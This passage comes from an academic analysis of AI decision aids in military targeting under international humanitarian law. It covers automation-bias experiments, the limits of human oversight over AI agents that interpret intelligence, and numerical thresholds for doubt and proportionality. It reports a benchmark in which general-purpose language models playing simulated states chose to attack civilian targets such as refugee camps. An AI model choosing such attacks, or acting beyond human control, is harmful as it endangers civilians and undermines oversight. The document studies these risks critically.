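This challenge leaves the instrumental view's claim about duty intact but threatens its claim about control, since people cannot correct for an influence they do not notice. It may also weaken the claim about purpose if an officer wants to strike a building chiefly because it is on the list. But even pencils and paper forms mediate how people think, and Greipl, writing on IHL, describes people and technology as shaping each other. A lawyer therefore needs to know whether a decision aid alters a judgement that the law requires someone to make.

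### Effects on legal judgement

In *Human-machine (learning) interactions*, a doctoral thesis in law, Woodcock (2026) examines how a new technology changes the assessments through which people apply IHL, whereas lawyers usually ask whether the technology complies with IHL. She regards these assessments as a practice of interpretation and argument, in which officers and their lawyers give terms such as "military objective" a meaning by using them in actual cases. She uses "human-machine (learning) interaction" to describe how these people interact with machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from examples.

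In *Human-machine (learning) interactions*, Woodcock accepts that practitioners may keep the capacity to decide. The software acts on their "choice architecture", the way options are presented to them. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level and cake on the bottom shelf will sell more fruit without banning cake. Woodcock discusses how decision-support systems frame information, trigger cognitive biases and create "seamless" conditions for deciding, in which speed and opacity play a part. She then traces three effects on legal reasoning.

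Software can change how people understand the facts. Woodcock points to a gap between what is statistically meaningful and what is legally relevant. Suppose a model links frequent phone changes among men to membership of an armed group. The link may hold across the population, but the law requires a judgement about a particular man, who may change phones because he repairs them. An officer who sees "frequent phone changes" highlighted in red may treat it as evidence of this man's conduct, although it is mostly evidence about other people.

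Second, the software affects how an officer applies legal standards expressed in words, such as doubt or excessive harm, because it presents the officer with numbers.

Woodcock's third effect is that legal categories can drift towards what is statistically normal. Additional Protocol I defines civilians negatively, as people who are not members of armed forces or similar groups, and does not describe how they behave. But a program trained to detect civilians learns from examples what civilians typically do. If most of the civilians in the data sleep at night and shop in the morning, a family fleeing along a road at three o'clock will score as less civilian than its neighbours. Officers who see such scores every day may gradually start to regard normal behaviour as part of being a civilian.

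*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes a series of experiments, unrelated to targeting, that make this kind of drift more plausible. Participants sorted items with the help of a biased AI and continued to make its errors after the experimenters took it away. They also carried the bias over to ambiguous items. The participants had apparently learned a new criterion from the AI, and were not just accepting its answers to save effort.

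Still, armies used crude categories such as "military-age male" long before machine learning. To show that software has altered a legal category, a researcher would need to compare how officers reason about similar cases with and without the software. No one has yet done this, so the third effect remains unproven, though there are good reasons to suspect it.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, finds that American and British military documents usually describe a hierarchy, with people in charge and machines as tools that make up for human weaknesses. A British paper, for example, proposes dividing tasks according to what people and machines each do best. Bode objects that handing a task to a machine changes the tasks left for people. An analyst who no longer searches footage has to supervise a program that does, and people are bad at staying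 alert while they watch a machine that rarely fails.

Bode therefore speaks of "distributed agency". She locates agency, the capacity to make choices and act, in the interaction between people and machines and not in either separately. People keep more of it when a program only sorts footage than when it predicts where enemy troops will go or recommends a strike. The machine's share also depends on people, because programmers chose its design and other workers labelled its data.

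This describes targeting better than the picture of a lone commander with a tool, but distributed influence over a decision does not by itself distribute the legal duties. A surgeon's decision may depend on a nurse, a scanner and an alarm, and the surgeon still has a duty to the patient. However, an investigator who looks only at the person who approved a strike will miss much of the explanation for it.

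### Experiments on advice from machines

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is the best-tested part of the philosophical claim. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss something because the machine did not alert them to it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice from a machine that deserves more trust.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how far people would follow a robot's advice in a simulated drone war. They first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the task seriously. In each round, participants saw a series of eight aerial images, each for about two thirds of a second. A symbol on each image marked the place as occupied by enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared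 without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard the robot's answer, answered again, and either fired a missile or withdrew. They completed twelve rounds.

The robot's answers were random, and it contradicted participants in half the trials, whatever they had said. It had introduced itself as fallible. In the first experiment, with 135 university students, participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot contradicted them. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent on first answers to 53.8 per cent after a contradiction. In the second experiment, with 423 American adults online, participants changed their identification in 67.3 per cent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41.3 per cent.

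The robot's appearance made little difference. Students followed a life-sized humanoid in the room about as often as a projection of it. Online, participants gave way in 67.9 per cent of cases to an animated humanoid and in 65.1 per cent to a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box. This matters for targeting because real decision aids look much more like the text box. Confidence had a clearer effect. Students who kept their answer had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave way.

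Deferring was more reasonable than the results make it look. Participants never learned whether they had been right, and even a good adviser would have contradicted them fairly often. If a person is right 72 per cent of the time and an independent adviser 90 per cent, they will disagree in about four trials out of twelve, which is hard to tell apart from six. If the students had deferred to that adviser in 58 per cent of disagreements, as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would have risen to about 83 per cent. The experiment shows that uncertain people defer to a machine they believe is competent, and that they may not find out when it is useless. Officers who rarely learn whether a destroyed building was a military target are in a comparable position.

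But the participants had no military training, and remembering a symbol is very different from assessing a target file. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble military procedures, and they call for studies with soldiers and police officers. They also suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice. Most participants deferred to the robot even though they had committed to an answer before hearing its answer, so the deliberation would have to involve more than recording a first impression.

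Knowledge of AI may affect how far people rely on its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft with the help of a human or an AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was greatest among those with a little more knowledge and experience, and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. If the pattern holds in armed forces, a one-hour introduction to a new targeting tool could leave operators more prone to automation bias than no introduction at all.

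Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. Each person had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, the participant then received a sometimes incorrect recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation came with a note that the adviser either had completed extensive testing or was still undergoing it.

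The cadets were harder to mislead than the civilians. Kahn and colleagues estimate that in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. The unadjusted figures, 3.9 and 9 per cent, are lower because they also count rounds in which the advice was right. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians made almost no distinction between the two. Whether the adviser was human hardly mattered to the cadets.

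Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that training had not reduced algorithm aversion. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include people who were right from the start and whose answers the AI only confirmed. It counts everyone who did not change their answer as having rejected the advice, and the number of trials roughly equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

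The main result supports the view that trained people can keep control of a decision aid, but it does not show that training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of answers right in the practice rounds, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but cannot remove every difference between an American military academy and the public of nine countries. The cadets were also students in their early twenties, and nobody has shown that tired officers several weeks into a campaign behave the same way.

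*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* examined a task in which people looked for undersea threats, sometimes with software that marked possible ones. The software did not improve performance at times of day when people were alert. When tired people used it, their detection did not decline, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A decision aid might thus help a night shift keep detecting threats while making its mistakes harder to correct.

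In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants were openly sceptical of a robot adviser. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and none mentioned following it blindly. People may be warier of a machine that offers moral advice than of one that identifies an aircraft. If so, a targeting system has most influence where it appears to supply only facts, even though a wrong fact can decide the moral question. Participants' written reasons are also weak evidence of whether they deferred to the robot, since someone who deferred without noticing would not report it.

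None of the aircraft or drone experiments measured errors of omission. Every recommendation in them concerned an object already in front of the participant. An analyst who relies on software to search a hundred hours of video does not see what it left out, and so has no chance to disagree. Accuracy does not solve this problem, because users have little reason to check a program that has been consistently right. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

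The experiments also do not cover deference ordered by superiors. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an officer who trusts a machine too much from one who follows a procedure that requires this trust. They think early reports that operators in Gaza had only seconds to decide on Lavender's recommendations were probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted. The officers who spoke to Abraham gave a different account, but they too described a general approval to adopt the lists. In both accounts, the more important decision may have been one that commanders made in advance, which training operators to be sceptical would not have reversed.

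Rejecting a decision aid's output can be as deadly as relying on it too much. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### AI agents and the final approval

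In these experiments, the machine answered a question that someone had set. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers systems that also determine which questions need answering. These AI agents combine a language model with tools such as databases, drones and other software. The model turns an instruction into a plan, uses the tools, examines the results and repeats these steps until it reaches the goal.

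One of her examples is a commander who believes that a hostage is in one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. The agent might find that three cameras recorded a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes. It might then send another drone because trees had shaded one view, discount an informant's report, and conclude that the hostage is in the third truck. If the commander then approves an attack on the other trucks, the commander has made the final decision, but nearly all the information used to tell the trucks apart came from the agent.

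Davidovic bases her argument on four features of agents. They can gather more data on their own initiative, interpret ambiguous reports, and divide a goal into smaller ones, which may alter what the commander intended. They also remember earlier tasks, so the same order can produce different results on different days. Engineers fixed the points at which older systems had to consult a person, whereas an agent's language model largely determines when that is necessary.

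She then proposes that, at a minimum, human judgement must form a key part of the explanation and justification of the outcome. The analysis of intelligence often explains why a force struck one object and not another. If an agent supplies the initiative and interpretation at that stage, human judgement no longer explains the choice. Davidovic concludes that using such agents to combine intelligence or manage a battle with lethal weapons is incompatible with context-appropriate human judgement and control, the standard under discussion at the UN. She does not extend this conclusion to every use of agents.

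Davidovic rejects the answer that people exercised their judgement when they built and tested the agent, because an agent that adapts its plan to changing circumstances may act in ways that neither the developer's nor the commander's intentions explain. She also doubts that people could supervise it as it works, because it does too much too quickly. She adds that a second AI monitoring it would also have to interpret events.

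It is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management platform made by the American company Anduril, relies on one. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which she quotes, calls for agents in tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

She raises the objection that a person still sees the evidence and makes the final decision. How much this helps depends on what the person can find out independently of the agent. A commander who can open the footage and look for the blue patch adds a second judgement, but one who sees only the agent's summary is checking the agent's conclusion against the agent's own account of the evidence. Engineers can make an agent stop before it moves a drone or releases a weapon, using ordinary code that the language model cannot override. It is much harder to build such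 a stop into how an agent interprets evidence, because an agent that discounts an informant's report takes no action that a safeguard could block.

The proposed minimum may also be too strict. A general who accepts an intelligence chief's reading of the trucks has not supplied the judgement that distinguishes them either. Few people would conclude that human judgement was absent, because the chief is human. But the general's approval contributes no more to distinguishing the trucks than it does when an AI agent reads them, so if final approval counts for little, the problem is older than AI agents.

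### Maps, staffs and what AI adds

Commanders have always relied on other people and equipment to see most of a war. Mapmakers leave out whatever they think unimportant, and a staff officer decides which three of forty reports the general will read. NATO did not use AI when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A defender of the instrumental view can therefore accept everything Ihde and Bode describe and still ask why it matters now, since lawyers held commanders to the rules of attack throughout this history.

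*A choking(?) engine of war* (Danielsson and Ljungkvist, 2022) examines targeting in the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The process already had formal stages and involved analysts, weapons engineers and lawyers. Danielsson and Ljungkvist argue that people still exercised agency within it, some by keeping it running as planned and others by modifying or obstructing it. Many scholars had regarded the process as so technical and bureaucratic that human agency was hard to find. Danielsson and Ljungkvist warn critics not to mistake the military's tidy diagram of targeting for what people did.

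Danielsson and Ljungkvist rely mainly on lessons-learned reports that armed forces and researchers wrote after the war, so their evidence is second-hand, and it predates the systems now in dispute. It still refutes the idea that agency disappears as soon as many people and machines share a task. They look for agency in the ruptures between what the organisation prescribes and what people do. It is visible, for example, when an analyst refuses to pass on a file or a lawyer sends it back.

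AI could remove many of these occasions for doubt. When a file passed through six people, each had a chance to object, even if most never did. If software combines the sources, drafts the description and suggests the weapon, the file may reach the approving officer without anyone having stopped to question it. The difference is one of degree, since armies tried to speed up targeting before they had AI. Having fewer people handle the file also means fewer can introduce an error. Software can create occasions for doubt too, as Palantir's new warnings about inconsistent intelligence do, but its buyers mostly want speed, and every pause slows the process.

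Ten analysts have different habits and blind spots, so they will disagree about some buildings, and their commander can use the disagreement to decide where to look again. If all ten use the same model, they may receive the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. A standard map can also give all its users the same mistake, but only about what is printed on it, and they can check the survey date. A model can repeat a mistaken interpretation in thousands of files, including files about places that nobody had mapped when engineers trained it.

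The largest change comes when software takes over interpretation. A human analyst who reads an intercepted call can explain that the word "wedding" might be a code, admit to being unsure, or refuse to call the house a target. The analyst can also be bound by law. Staff who used a map still had to interpret the call themselves, so dependence on maps is a poor precedent for dependence on an agent. A language model can produce an explanation on request, but the explanation may not match the process that led to its answer, and the model has no legal duties to the people in the house. When a general relied on a staff, people with legal duties made the judgements that the general left to them. If an agent has interpreted the call, the approving officer may be the first person with such duties to consider whether it was about a real wedding, and may have only the agent's summary to rely on.

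## Expressing doubt, proportionality and reasonableness in numbers

An officer deciding whether to approve an attack sees a summary full of figures, such as a score of 0.91 or an estimate of five people in a house, but must apply rules that contain almost no figures. The rules refer to "doubt", "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions, and lawyers judge an attack by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information. So either someone turns these words into figures before the software runs, or the officer has to work out afterwards what the figures mean in law.

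### Why a program needs a threshold

A speed camera cannot enforce a sign that says "drive carefully near the school", although a driver can obey it. Engineers have to give the camera a figure, such as 30 kilometres an hour, to compare with the speed it measures. Much targeting software works by similar comparisons. A program can hold back "doubtful" buildings only after someone has specified what makes a building doubtful, for example a score below 0.8.

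*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) argues that this need will change the law. Vestner thinks states left the rules open partly because soldiers need rules they can grasp quickly in battle, and partly because governments wanted to keep their freedom of action. To use AI, states would have to spell out how they apply each rule. He expects this to make eight legal terms more objective, including military advantage, doubt, excessiveness and feasibility.

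Some of these terms lose more meaning than others when they are expressed in numbers. Under the ICRC's guidance, which remains controversial, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if an act meets three conditions. The act must be harmful enough, it must cause the harm directly, and it must have a "belligerent nexus", meaning roughly that the person acts to help one side against the other. Suppose two men siphon fuel from a parked army lorry, one to stop a convoy and the other to sell the fuel. A camera would record the same movements from both. Vestner expects software to infer such intentions from behaviour, and accepts that it may ignore them altogether in comparable cases, such as whether a wounded soldier means to go on fighting. Ignoring intention would be easier to program, but the software would then treat the thief as a fighter, which the guidance does not allow.

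### Doubt as a percentage

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) applies the same presumption to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Neither the articles nor customary law settle how much doubt is enough. Vestner suggests that armed forces could choose a level of certainty, such as 80 per cent, above which they no longer count as in doubt. He adds that the level could vary with the situation or the target but could never be below 50 per cent, because the attacker would then be more uncertain than certain.

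Suppose an army attacks 1,000 people, is 80 per cent certain that each is a combatant, and has estimated its certainty correctly. About 200 of them will be civilians. The army could not count their deaths as incidental harm under the rule of proportionality, because it targeted them. At 50 per cent certainty, about 500 would be civilians, and few people would say that an army that expects to be wrong half the time is free of doubt. Vestner offers 50 per cent only as a logical minimum. But no army can wait for certainty, and a soldier who had to be 99 per cent sure before returning fire at a window would often be killed first. A lower threshold for soldiers in immediate danger and a higher one for a headquarters with a week to plan seem closer to what the treaty requires than any single figure.

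One advantage of writing down the required level of certainty as a figure is that a lawyer can object that 80 per cent is too low, and an investigator can check whether a headquarters lowered it to 70 in a week when it was running short of targets. Without a figure, two officers may both record that they had no doubt about a target while having very different levels of certainty in mind, and nobody can compare those levels.

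However, the confidence score a model attaches to its output is usually a different figure. Engineers call a model well calibrated if about 83 of every 100 outputs with a score of 0.83 are correct. They check calibration on test images, and it may not hold in another town or in winter. A high score for "lorry", even if the label is correct, does not show whether the lorry is carrying rockets.

Klonowska concludes in her thesis that confidence scores do not translate directly into legal doubt. She argues that the scores cannot reliably represent the decision-maker's certainty or the lawfulness of an attack without an understanding of how the system performs where soldiers are using it. She also finds that armed forces struggle to interpret the scores, that users often become frustrated with them, and that some forces experiment with preset thresholds so that users reject the system less often.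 A threshold chosen for that reason may make the software more popular without improving the evidence about a target.

Even a perfectly calibrated probability would omit two legally relevant facts: what evidence it rests on and whether more could be gathered. Two files might both give an 80 per cent probability that a house is a command post. The first combines three independent sources, and analysts have nothing left to check. The second relies on a single phone record, and a drone could fly over the house in an hour. The duty to verify obliges the officer with the second file to send the drone, even though the probabilities are equal.

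### One flag, two districts

How much doubt a program's warning should leave also depends on what share of the people it screens are fighters, just as the tank-recognition software was right far more often in the desert than on the roads. In a district with 100,000 adults, of whom 2,000 are fighters, a system that flags 90 per cent of fighters and 2 per cent of everyone else would flag 1,800 fighters and 1,960 other people, so about 48 per cent of those flagged would be fighters. If 20,000 of the adults were fighters, the same system would flag 18,000 fighters and 1,600 other people, and about 92 per cent of those flagged would be fighters.

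| | 2,000 fighters | 20,000 fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians in the district | 98,000 | 80,000 |
| Fighters flagged (90%) | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| Civilians flagged (2%) | 1,960 | 1,600 |
| All people flagged | 3,760 | 19,600 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 47.9% | 91.8% |

In the first district, a flagged person is slightly more likely to be a civilian than a fighter. In the second, more than nine in ten flagged people are fighters. The screen could show the same red symbol in both districts.

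The arithmetic is simpler in odds. The system is 45 times as likely to flag a fighter as it is to flag a civilian (90 divided by 2), so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by 45. The odds rise from 1 to 49 to 45 to 49 in the first district, and from 1 to 4 to 45 to 4 in the second. The flag is equally strong evidence in both districts, and the results differ only because the starting odds differ.

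Whether a flag meets a fixed threshold therefore depends on the estimated number of fighters in the district, which has nothing to do with the flagged person. With this system alone, a flag reaches 80 per cent certainty only if at least about 8.2 per cent of the adults in a district are fighters, and 50 per cent certainty only if at least about 2.2 per cent are. If intelligence staff revised their estimate for the first district from 2,000 fighters to 2,200, the certainty of every flag there would rise from just below 50 per cent to just above it. Hardly any intelligence service knows the strength of an armed group that precisely, and a headquarters that wanted more targets could get them by raising its estimate.

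The number of fighters in a district is relevant to a judgement about one resident, just as a soldier who sees a figure moving in a trench at the front has more reason to think it is a fighter than one who sees the same figure in a market. But that number describes the district and is the same for the baker as for the rocket engineer, so an officer also needs evidence about the person. Suppose an informant who doesn't know about the flag names a flagged resident of the first district, and such informants are ten times as likely to name a given fighter as a given civilian. The odds that the resident is a fighter rise from 45:49 to 450:49, a probability of about 90 per cent. If the informant is repeating a rumour that began with the software, the odds do not change.

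The example also shows why a single error rate can mislead an officer who is not told what it measures. The rate of about 10 per cent reported for Lavender could mean that one in ten people on its list was a civilian. It could also mean that the system wrongly flagged one in ten of the civilians it examined. In a population with few fighters, most of the people on the list would then be civilians.

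### From body counts to casualty limits

Armed forces were turning judgements about war into figures long before they had machine learning. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (Dorsey, 2026) traces this practice from the Vietnam War to current AI systems. In Vietnam, the United States used the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure progress in the countryside with indicators such as enemy presence and the degree of government control. The system relied on subjective reports and manipulated data, so its results looked more exact than they were. Critics gave the name "McNamara fallacy", after the defence secretary Robert McNamara, to the wider error of relying on what can be measured and disregarding everything else.

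Later American programs estimated the harm a particular strike would do. Staff now routinely use a collateral damage estimation methodology, which sorts strikes into five levels of risk using past strikes, probabilities and models of explosions. Vestner describes one program that predicts who lives in an area from the types of vehicle parked there. The commander still decides whether the expected harm is acceptable, but usually starts from a numerical estimate.

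American forces also set limits on the expected number of civilian deaths, called non-combatant casualty cut-off values. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites reported limits of 30 deaths during the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and 35 in Afghanistan in 2008. For strikes expected to exceed the limit, officers had to seek approval from as high as the defence secretary. These limits governed who could authorise a strike and did not define what was proportionate. With a limit of 30, a strike expected to kill 12 civilians in order to kill one sentry would be plainly unlawful, yet no senior official would have to review it. A strike expected to kill 31 might be lawful if it stopped an attack on a city.

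Dorsey fears that such limits nevertheless influence what commanders consider acceptable. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. A commander who works with a limit of 30 for months may come to think of 12 as a low number. This is plausible, but the history does not show how the same commanders would have judged the same strikes without the limits. Limits can also restrain commanders. American forces sometimes set the limit at zero, so that any strike expected to kill a civilian required a decision at a senior level. According to Dorsey, the Pentagon had dropped the limits from its doctrine by 2018.

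Her point about the order of the legal duties does not depend on psychology. She treats proportionality as a last safeguard that applies to the harm remaining after an attacker has taken every feasible precaution. If waiting until night would reduce the expected deaths from 12 to two without reducing the military advantage, the commander must wait, even if 12 would not be excessive. A screen that shows "12, below limit" in green encourages the commander to approve the earlier strike. The number is accurate, but the commander should assess proportionality only after considering precautions such as waiting.

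Numerical thresholds can also rule out the precaution that would save more lives. Vestner suggests that a force might treat a precaution as not feasible if its chance of preventing civilian harm is below, for instance, 20 per cent and it conflicts sharply with military needs. Suppose a telephone warning has a 15 per cent chance of saving 40 people, and a different fuse has a 60 per cent chance of saving one. The warning would save six people on average and the fuse fewer than one, but only the warning falls below the threshold and could be ruled out. Engineers could fix this by using the expected number of lives saved instead of the chance of success. They would then have to decide how much risk to the force's own soldiers is acceptable for each expected life saved, a judgement otherwise left to the commander who decides what is "feasible".

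### Weighing deaths against military advantage

Counting deaths is easier than weighing them against a military advantage. Vestner quotes the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, who likened the two to apples and oranges and called comparing them an art.

Tomasz Zurek and colleagues have built a computational model that compares civilian harm with military advantage. According to Vestner, it divides harm into civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, and military advantage into elements such as ground gained, disruption of the enemy and protection of one's own forces. It gives each element a numerical weight for its importance and also accounts for probabilities.

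A much simplified example with invented figures shows how the result depends on the chosen weights. Suppose military staff give each civilian death a weight of 10 and each injury a weight of 3. They expect a strike on a bridge to kill four people and injure ten, so the expected harm is 70. They value a two-day delay to an enemy brigade at 100 and think it 80 per cent likely, so the expected advantage is 80. The program accepts the strike because the advantage is greater than the harm. If the staff had given each death a weight of 13, the harm would have been 82 and the program would have rejected the strike, although the facts were the same. No sensor or test can determine which weight is correct.

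The model makes the staff's values visible. If a headquarters gave a civilian death a weight of 10 in March and 6 in June, a lawyer could demand to know why. Commanders who make this judgment in their heads may change their standards just as much without noticing. A staff could use the model only to find strikes where its commanders' decisions seem inconsistent, and leave each decision to a person.

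Engineers could train a model on past decisions instead of choosing weights themselves. They would need thousands of attacks correctly labelled as proportionate or excessive, but no such dataset exists, and courts have judged very few attacks in this way. There are more records of what commanders approved, but a model trained on them would learn what commanders tend to approve, including attacks they were wrong to approve.

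Woodcock, the legal scholar who studies how software alters legal reasoning, objects to both approaches. She distinguishes programs that recommend an answer on proportionality from those that only supply information for it. She considers the first kind unsuitable because the rule requires a commander to reason about one attack in its circumstances and to take the value of human life seriously, whereas a model compares the attack with patterns in its data. She thinks the second kind can help but may still steer the commander by selecting what seems relevant. At a minimum, she wants commanders to understand broadly how the system works and why it produced a given output, and to be able to justify how they used it.

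Someone who cares mainly about results could reply that the rule exists to protect civilians, so if a program's recommendations led to fewer deaths for the same military gain, it would be odd to reject them for using the wrong kind of reasoning. This reply is strong where people can measure the result, as when choosing between two fuses. It is weaker when the question is whether civilian harm would be excessive, because nobody has an independent list of right answers to test the program against. A lawyer can then examine only the reasoning, and has very little to examine if the program gives no reasons for its recommendation.

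### Software that imitates a reasonable commander

The standard of the reasonable commander is supposed to prevent this kind of judgement from becoming arbitrary. It compares the commander's decision with the one a competent and honest officer would have made in the same position, given what the commander could know at the time. Some developers have tried to build this standard into software. Klonowska examined these attempts and concludes that their outputs are neither objective nor reasonable in the legal sense. Developers make subjective choices when they select data and design a model, and the software then applies those choices to every case. In her account, this shifts authority over what counts as reasonable towards the system's designers.

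Suppose developers training a model ask ten experienced officers whether each of 500 invented attacks would be reasonable. In one case, six say yes and four say no. If the developers go by the majority, they label the attack "reasonable", and the training data won't show that four officers disagreed. If they instead require eight votes out of ten, the model would classify fewer attacks as reasonable. Both methods are defensible, and the choice between them could affect more attacks than any single commander will ever order. The developers also choose the officers, and a panel of artillery officers might well give different answers from one that included people who had worked in hospitals under fire.

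A single answer also fits the reasonableness standard poorly, because two reasonable commanders can lawfully reach opposite decisions about the same attack. Once a system has labelled the attack "reasonable", an officer who uses the freedom to refuse it seems to be acting unreasonably.

The reasonableness standard also covers what a commander did before deciding. An officer who approves a strike after ten minutes of checking may act reasonably, while one who approves the same strike without opening the file does not. A program that assesses only the attack would rate both officers the same. To distinguish them, it would need a record of what each officer read and asked, and someone would still have to decide how much checking was enough in the time available.

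### Does a figure make the law more objective?

Vestner predicts that statistical certainty at preset levels will probably replace the standard of the reasonable commander. He thinks it more plausible that these figures will spread to decisions people make without AI than that computers will have a separate body of rules, because it is simpler for an army to use the same definitions everywhere. Allies who fight together would share their figures, and common standards might follow. He argues that this need not make war less humane, since people can program humane aims into the process.

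Vestner shows that figures can make a standard explicit and its application consistent, but not that the figures would be right. If ten headquarters all use a weight of 6 for a civilian death, they will be consistent, but the weight may still be far too low. Vestner uses "objective" mainly to mean that the law becomes clearer and easier to calculate, and much of his case holds on that reading. Readers who take the word to mean "no longer a matter of opinion" would be misled, because choosing the figures is still a matter of opinion.

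Even the gain in clarity depends on states publishing their thresholds. Armed forces often classify their rules of engagement, and a secret threshold does not make the law clearer to civilians, courts or other states. Vestner concedes that states may prefer to keep their leeway. A software setting can also become customary law only if states come to see it as legally required, and they never saw the American casualty limits that way. An army could adopt an 80 per cent threshold as policy and later drop it without claiming that the Protocol had changed.

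Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, regards the effort to calculate the law as part of the problem. The title refers to people's wish to use military technology to rise above their enemies, by striking from out of reach, and above themselves, by replacing fallible human judgement with something more rational. He thinks lawyers assist in this when they treat law as logic that engineers could in principle code. He wants a law of war that cannot be reduced to an algorithm and has room for subjectivity, emotion and imagination. He draws on an old philosophical critique of AI that sees the danger more in the poverty of machine intelligence than in its power.

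The bridge example partly supports him. The program could only add up the weights that the staff gave it, and somebody had to imagine what four deaths on a road would mean. But subjectivity includes prejudice, and emotion includes the wish for revenge. A commander who approves a strike in a rage after losing three soldiers is also exercising judgement as a person in a particular situation. If nothing in the assessment can be counted or compared, the relatives of the dead will find it hard to show that the commander was wrong. A demand for human judgement also needs a test of whether that judgement was good, and reasons that other people can examine are a better candidate for that test than feeling.

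Disagreement among experts is a problem for both writers. Vestner reports that the ICRC brought international experts together in 2016 to clarify proportionality, including when harm is excessive, and that they achieved little clarity. If specialists cannot agree, a state that picks a number is making new policy rather than recording a shared understanding of the law, and its allies may pick a different number. But the same disagreement means that civilians are protected unequally when each case depends on a commander's sense of proportion. Whether a family lives or dies may depend on which of two honest officers is on duty. An army could reduce this inequality without a formula, for example by having a second officer assess a sample of strikes without seeing the first assessment, and by discussing the cases where they differ.

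### Language models that choose targets

Vestner assumes that software needs precise parameters. This is true of a program with a threshold, but people can instruct a language model in ordinary English. An officer could tell it to propose attacks that avoid excessive civilian harm, and it would produce a list even if no one had defined "excessive".

Drinkall tested which actions three such models would choose. He used the ordinary versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google DeepMind's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, not adapted for military use. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six fictional states in an air conflict that lasted 14 turns. Each turn, every state could take three of 30 actions, which ranged from diplomacy to attacks on airbases, railway stations and hospitals. Each model played 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions.

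LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one civilian target in about two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. On average they chose 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian targets per simulation. These were small shares of the 252 actions possible in each simulation (six states taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns). But the civilian targets were places such as refugee camps and residential areas, where even one attack would be a serious violation if a person approved it. The region made no clear difference to how often the models chose civilian targets. The models differed much less in how often they attacked "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which may be lawful targets if they meet the definition of a military objective.

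The benchmark also measured the models' apparent tolerance for harm. Drinkall gave each type of civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, averaged from three real attacks of the past decade. A railway station counted as 30 and a hospital as 210. The average for the civilian and dual-use targets the models chose rose from 16.5 expected deaths in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These figures have, on a small scale, the same problem they are meant to expose, because an empty station at night counts the same as a full one at rush hour. Drinkall accepts this and uses them only to compare models.

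No human players took part, so the results cannot show that people would have chosen better. The companies have since released newer models, and armed forces may train theirs differently. The results are more useful for testing whether AI brings uniformity. Three models played the same scenarios with the same menu of actions and chose civilian targets at very different rates, and one model could attack a civilian target in one simulation and none in the next. An army that replaced one language model with another could change how its planning software treats civilians without editing any rules.

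A lawyer who finds a threshold of 80 per cent in a targeting program can object to it and have it raised. If a language model ranks the targets, the lawyer may find only an instruction to avoid excessive harm, worded as in the treaty. The lawyer would then have to run the model many times to find out what it treats as excessive.

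## What human control over weapons and targeting requires

An officer who orders a language model to avoid excessive harm controls the outcome only if the officer can predict and limit what the model will do with the order. The same is true of simpler devices. Someone who releases the brake of an empty lorry on a hill causes whatever damage follows, but few people would say that person used the lorry to knock down a particular fence. Control therefore adds a condition to the instrumental view. A device remains someone's instrument only while that person can make it serve their purpose, and can stop or confine it when it does not.

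Nearly every state in the UN talks accepts that people must in some sense control weapons. States disagree about how much a person has to know and do, and about whether control before launch is enough.

### The origin of the phrase

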